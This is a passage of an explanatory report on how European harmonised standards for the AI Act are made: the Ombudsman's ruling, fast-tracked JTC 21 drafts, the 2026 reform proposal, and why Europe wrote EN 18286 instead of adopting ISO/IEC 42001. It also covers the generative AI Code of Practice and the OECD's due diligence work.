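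The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to her official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

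The Ombudsman cleared the Commission, but her decision supports Hallensleben's argument only indirectly. She examined the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, and she didn't find that JTC 21 represents everyone affected. Her concern about transparency also matters for his argument, because if a standard's legitimacy comes from the people who agreed to it, the public needs to be able to find out who they were. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben published a dashboard of the committee's work items, which he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee, but it lists the drafts without showing who is writing them.

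### Shortcuts to meet the deadline

Inclusion also takes time. According to a presentation in a Council of the EU document, many of the experts who joined the AI work were new to drafting standards, and building consensus among so many views slows the process. By autumn 2025 the standards were late, and the standards bodies decided to change the procedure.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that their technical boards had agreed on "exceptional" measures at a meeting on 14–16 October. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry had a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

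This weakens consensus by Hallensleben's definition. For example, if ANEC noticed during the enquiry that a draft on bias let hiring software overlook disabled applicants, but the national members approved the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the gap in it. Firms could then rely on it until the next version came out, unless the Commission's reviewers objected. Because ANEC has no vote, it would have lost its best chance to get the text changed in time.

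CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations. They also pointed out that every draft would still go to the working groups and to public enquiry. A faster standard also has some value for the people it protects if the alternative is a further delay to the law.

Many of the people drafting the standards were unhappy with the fast-tracking. ETUC's newsletter reported concerns among working group experts. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members had warned of damage to consensus and "serious unintended consequences". MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reported opposition from several key people. None of these accounts named the objectors. According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The committee has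 to make difficult value choices on these subjects, which made broad agreement on these drafts especially important.

Hallensleben responded by preparing an implementation plan with the working group convenors and project leaders that, according to ETUC's newsletter, took the concerns into account. His January 2026 slides still included a stage for working through comments after the enquiry, so JTC 21 may have used the shortcut less than the boards allowed. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026 and adoption followed in July, which left nearly six months for revisions. These dates don't show what happened to the six delayed drafts.

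### What the 2026 reform would change

The Commission has since proposed changing the rules for all European standards. The Brussels Times reports in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) that the proposal was announced on 6 October. Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the new regulation would repeal the 2012 law, which is also the basis for the Annex III organisations.

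EUbusiness reported that European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and would also face requirements on transparency and accountability. The duties on national bodies could matter most, because those bodies control the votes and some of their AI committees have hardly any civil society members. The changes EUbusiness described don't include votes for the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other groups at European level.

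The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, allow interim documents to support conformity, and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. The proposal includes conditions and safeguards for outside specifications, but unless these require a similar range of participants, companies could rely on documents that were not agreed through the kind of consensus Hallensleben describes.

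Small-business groups have mixed feelings about the proposal. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release, SBS and two allied organisations welcomed that the framework for inclusion would largely survive. But they warned that the proposal seems to limit funded stakeholder organisations to standards that the Commission has requested. They also wanted assurance that the cost of making standards free to read wouldn't come out of the money for small-firm experts. They again called for stronger representation on 3 December in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). The limit might make little difference to harmonised AI standards, which the Commission did request, but it could make it harder for these organisations to follow the international work that JTC 21 draws on.

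Others would take harmonised standards out of the current system. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, published highlights of a hearing on the standardisation rules in March. At the hearing, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that civil society faces financial barriers and people with disabilities face accessibility barriers, particularly at national level. He argued that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop these standards instead.

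The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the Commission's proposal. It will probably come too late to change who writes the first set of AI standards.

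## How European standards relate to international AI standards

JTC 21 gets some of its material from SC 42, the international AI committee, where the US and China also take part. The question of who sets Europe's rules therefore involves countries outside Europe too.

Hallensleben (2025), in *The Role of European Standardization for AI*, drew the system as three tiers: national committees, such as Germany's NA 043-01-42; JTC 21 at the European level; and SC 42 at the global level. SC 42 belongs to a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and has led international work on AI since 2018. It has even more experts than JTC 21.

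Standards bodies in more than 50 countries have national committees that follow and vote on AI standards at the European level, the international level, or both. A German expert can help write a text in SC 42 and later help decide how Germany votes on adopting it in Europe.

National standards bodies are free to ignore international standards, which don't automatically override European ones. But members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard, unchanged, as a national standard. The members include the British, Swiss and Turkish bodies, so EN 18286 also becomes a national standard in countries where the AI Act is not domestic law.

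Two agreements govern how the European and international levels work together. The Vienna Agreement covers CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement covers CENELEC and IEC. They give JTC 21 several ways to use international work:

- **Direct adoption:** the European bodies take over an international standard as it stands.
- **Modified adoption:** they take it over with European changes.
- **Parallel development:** the two levels work on a common draft and vote on it at about the same time.

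If none of these works, JTC 21 writes its own standard, such as EN 18286, which people in the field call "home-grown". By contrast, a draft on logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, carries both European and international labels.

Hallensleben wants JTC 21 to reuse as much of SC 42's output as possible, to save time and to keep the two sets of standards consistent. In his September 2025 slides, he recommended direct or modified adoption "wherever possible", but only "judicious use" of parallel development. He didn't explain the difference in the slides, but one likely reason is that parallel development makes a European deadline depend on a global committee, many of whose members don't have to comply with the AI Act.

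He made a similar case in a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC (2025), he called for EU-specific standards that align with international ones while meeting regional legal requirements. A standard can't always do both, as JTC 21 found with quality management. In the keynote, he also recalled that his work on AI standards began in an IEC group on AI ethics, which he led jointly with Tangli Liu of the Chinese institute CESI.

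### Why Europe did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets out how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. It came out in December 2023, and Hallensleben's slides describe a "global wave" of consulting and testing services that followed. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, so adopting the international standard looked like an easy way to cover quality management, one of the ten areas on the Commission's list.

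The Commission said no. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they understand risk and in what their management systems are for. Hallensleben's slides list three mismatches:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | What the AI Act needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Uncertainty | Harm, weighted by its probability |
| Subject | An organisation | A product |
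| Focus | Good practice | Measurable, enforceable requirements |

The most important difference is in the definition of risk. ISO's general vocabulary defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, as product safety standards usually do.

In an example with invented numbers, the CV-screening firm discussed earlier faces a 10% chance each year of an outage that would lose it €500,000 in business, an expected loss of €50,000. Its tool also wrongly marks down people with career gaps, so 200 of the 10,000 applicants it sorts each year lose a fair chance at a job, and few of them will ever find out. The firm estimates a 1% chance of a scandal that would cost it €1 million, an expected loss of €10,000.

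The outage is five times as important as the bias if the firm considers only its own financial objectives, but the bias is far more important if it considers harm to applicants, because the outage only delays their applications.

This example is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard also requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and society, and a firm can make fair treatment one of its objectives. A conscientious firm would probably find the problem with career gaps under either approach. But the organisation has a lot of say over its objectives and how much risk it will accept, and an authority that has to presume legal compliance needs firmer requirements.

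The same goes for the choice of safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, and an organisation selects the ones it needs and justifies leaving out the others. Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard must not leave this kind of decision to the provider.

### What the European standard adds

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, prEN 18286, and the draft went out to public enquiry in October 2025. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, according to the part reproduced in CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This may surprise people who know the word from ordinary business management, because a hiring tool that customers love would still be poor quality if it broke the Act's rules on data.

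Under the draft, the provider is to identify the legal requirements that apply to it and have a strategy for meeting them. The draft then covers the product's design, testing, data management, deployment and later changes. Separate clauses cover monitoring the product after it goes on sale and reporting serious incidents. The draft also distinguishes the risk that the management system will work badly from risks connected with the product.

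A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would cover some of this work for the CV-screening firm. The firm would still have to check its procedures against Article 17, such as whom it notifies if the tool causes serious harm and what it does when an update changes how the tool ranks people. The draft defines a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks the rules or "has caused or is causing harm", which is broad enough to include a letter from a rejected applicant.

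An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights and how to estimate the effects on affected people. That could let applicants influence how a firm runs its system, even though they had little say in the standard itself. But the annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

Although the draft was developed in Europe, it borrows heavily from international standards. It takes many of its definitions, including those of audit, competence and conformity, from ISO and IEC's common rules for management standards. Two annexes match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. This is close to Hallensleben's recommendation to write a European text where the law needs one and reuse international material that fits.

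The formal vote on the finished standard closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the standard in October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. By then, firms had been waiting 34 months since ISO/IEC 42001 appeared.

Drafting accounted for only part of that wait. According to Smith, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard didn't fully match the Act, and the European project wasn't approved until October 2024. Publication followed 21 months later. That is faster than the six-year average the Commission wants to cut. However, the average may cover more of the process, and the experts had probably discussed the subject before the project formally began.

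### The case for using international standards unchanged

Companies that sell in many countries have good reason to want one standard everywhere. If the CV-screening firm also has customers in Canada and Japan, it might keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for them and use EN 18286 for Europe, which could mean two sets of documents and two audits for one product. The extra cost would burden a small firm more than Microsoft, and it might lead a foreign competitor to stay out of the European market. Consultants and certifiers who have built a business around ISO/IEC 42001 also gain if more regulators accept it.

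Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, standards bodies should likewise base their standards on international ones where these exist. The agreement allows exceptions where an international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because it gives too little protection.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes European standardisation as relying "preferably" on international standards, with new ones where the existing texts don't match the AI Act. So the Commission and advocates of a single global standard both prefer international standards, and disagree mainly about how closely those standards must match the Act.

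The draft EN 18286 reduces the double work somewhat. It doesn't require a separate quality management system, so a firm can build the European requirements into the one it already has. The annex that maps the clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 should help. But the firm still can't use its existing certificate to get the presumption of conformity.

Others fear that reusing international standards would bring choices made outside EU law into the EU's legal system. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief by seven researchers, warned that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act aims to protect individuals. The brief gave the researchers' own views, not the Commission's official position, but the Commission later took much the same position on ISO/IEC 42001. Hallensleben's slides list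 "Global companies shape European standards" among the challenges, next to European interests and sovereignty.

This fear is reasonable. If JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 and the Commission had cited it, a concept of risk agreed in a committee that includes the US and China would have become part of EU law. But US companies can also influence European drafts through JTC 21, so writing a standard in Europe doesn't keep their preferences out. Imported texts also need the same approval from national bodies and the Commission as those written in Europe.

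How much Europe can safely reuse depends on the subject. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre's researchers saw some usable international material in several areas, and different gaps in each:

| Area | What Europe could build on | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A planned ISO/IEC taxonomy | Concrete requirements for the information providers must supply |
| Cybersecurity | Existing information security standards | Protection against AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data |
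| Conformity assessment | ISO's general principles | Procedures for applying them to high-risk AI |
| Quality management | Some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on the product and on the risks the Act addresses |

They were more sceptical of the international work on risk management, which took "a very different approach". For data, they wanted measures tailored to the risks a provider had identified, and evidence to justify the choice of quality metrics.

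The Commission's decision on ISO/IEC 42001 seems right, given the two definitions of risk, but it doesn't count against international standards in general. For example, a common format for log entries can serve an American bank and a European regulator equally well. The case for a European standard is much stronger where the standard has to specify whose harm counts or how much harm is acceptable.

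### Generative AI and the Code of Practice

Neither JTC 21 nor SC 42 had done much work on generative AI when Hallensleben wrote his paper in late 2024. He reported that JTC 21 had no work item on problems specific to generative AI, and that discussions in ISO and IEC were early and mostly informal, with no draft yet. SC 42 had set up most of its programme between 2018 and 2021, before the boom in generative AI, and that programme fully occupied its experts. The Commission's first standardisation request didn't mention generative AI either. Officials drafted it in 2022, when the proposed Act didn't yet cover the subject.

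Hallensleben suggested topics for future standards, including test methods for generative models, measures of their energy and other resource use, licences for training on public web content, and watermarks for AI-generated material. He thought the capabilities of the underlying models might have started to level off. They have since kept improving fast, so the technology still lacks the stability he considers normal before standardisation begins.

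In Europe, a code of practice filled the gap. Hallensleben compared it with harmonised standards in several talks during 2025:

| | Harmonised standards from JTC 21 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems (Articles 8 to 15) | General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) |
| Place in the value chain | Late, near the final use | Early, at the model |
| Procedure | General CEN and CENELEC rules | Custom process run by the AI Office, with outside facilitators |
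| Who decides | National standards bodies from about 25 countries | The AI Office |

The last row is the most important for his theory of legitimacy. Many groups contributed to the code, but they didn't have to reach the near-unanimity that he expects of a standard, because a public authority had the final say. This allowed a much shorter timetable and gave the public an identifiable institution to hold responsible. Those who think standards bodies lack the authority to decide on fundamental rights might prefer this arrangement. Its weakness is that a group that loses an argument with the AI Office can't hold up the text as it could in JTC 21.

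In his September 2025 slides, Hallensleben presented both instruments as voluntary paths to compliance "with legal certainty". This overstates the legal certainty the code offers, since following it brings no presumption of conformity.

In his slides *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, dated 8 May 2025, Hallensleben (2025) wrote that he expected a standardisation request based on the code in the second half of that year. Six days later, in Norway, he called it only a potential step, and by September his comparison no longer included it. The Commission had not made such a request by October 2026.

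Generative AI can still come under JTC 21's standards as part of a high-risk system, such as the CV-screening firm's tool if it is built on a large language model. The Joint Research Centre's researchers wanted the standards to work for such systems too, and noted that existing international standards didn't address many modern AI systems. This also limits reuse, since an older international standard may fit the law well but contain little about how a language model ranks CVs.

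### An international equivalent?

Hallensleben argues that the New Legislative Framework cannot have a direct international equivalent because no comparable regulatory institutions exist at that level. SC 42 can write a global standard, but no global regulator can set the legal requirements behind it or tell national authorities to presume that a company complies.

In his view, the nearest thing is the OECD's work to add AI governance to its due diligence guidance, which covers how companies should identify and deal with the harm their business may cause. He co-chairs the expert group involved, so he is not a neutral observer. Much as in the European system, the guidance would set high-level requirements and point companies to existing standards for putting them into practice. When he wrote the paper, he expected political agreement and publication in 2025.

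His May 2025 slides connect the project to the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and mention their "existing enforcement mechanism". Governments that sign up to the guidelines must set up National Contact Points, which hear complaints about companies and try to mediate. These offices can embarrass a company, but they can't fine it or take its product off the market. Following a recommended standard may help a company defend itself against a complaint, but it creates no presumption of conformity with any law.

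The slides also list standards and frameworks that the new chapter would point to, including ISO 31000, which treats risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, and IEC Guide 51, which treats it as harm and its probability. The OECD can recommend both because it doesn't have to decide whether a particular product is legal. A company could therefore follow the OECD's advice using the same idea of risk that led the Commission to reject ISO/IEC 42001.
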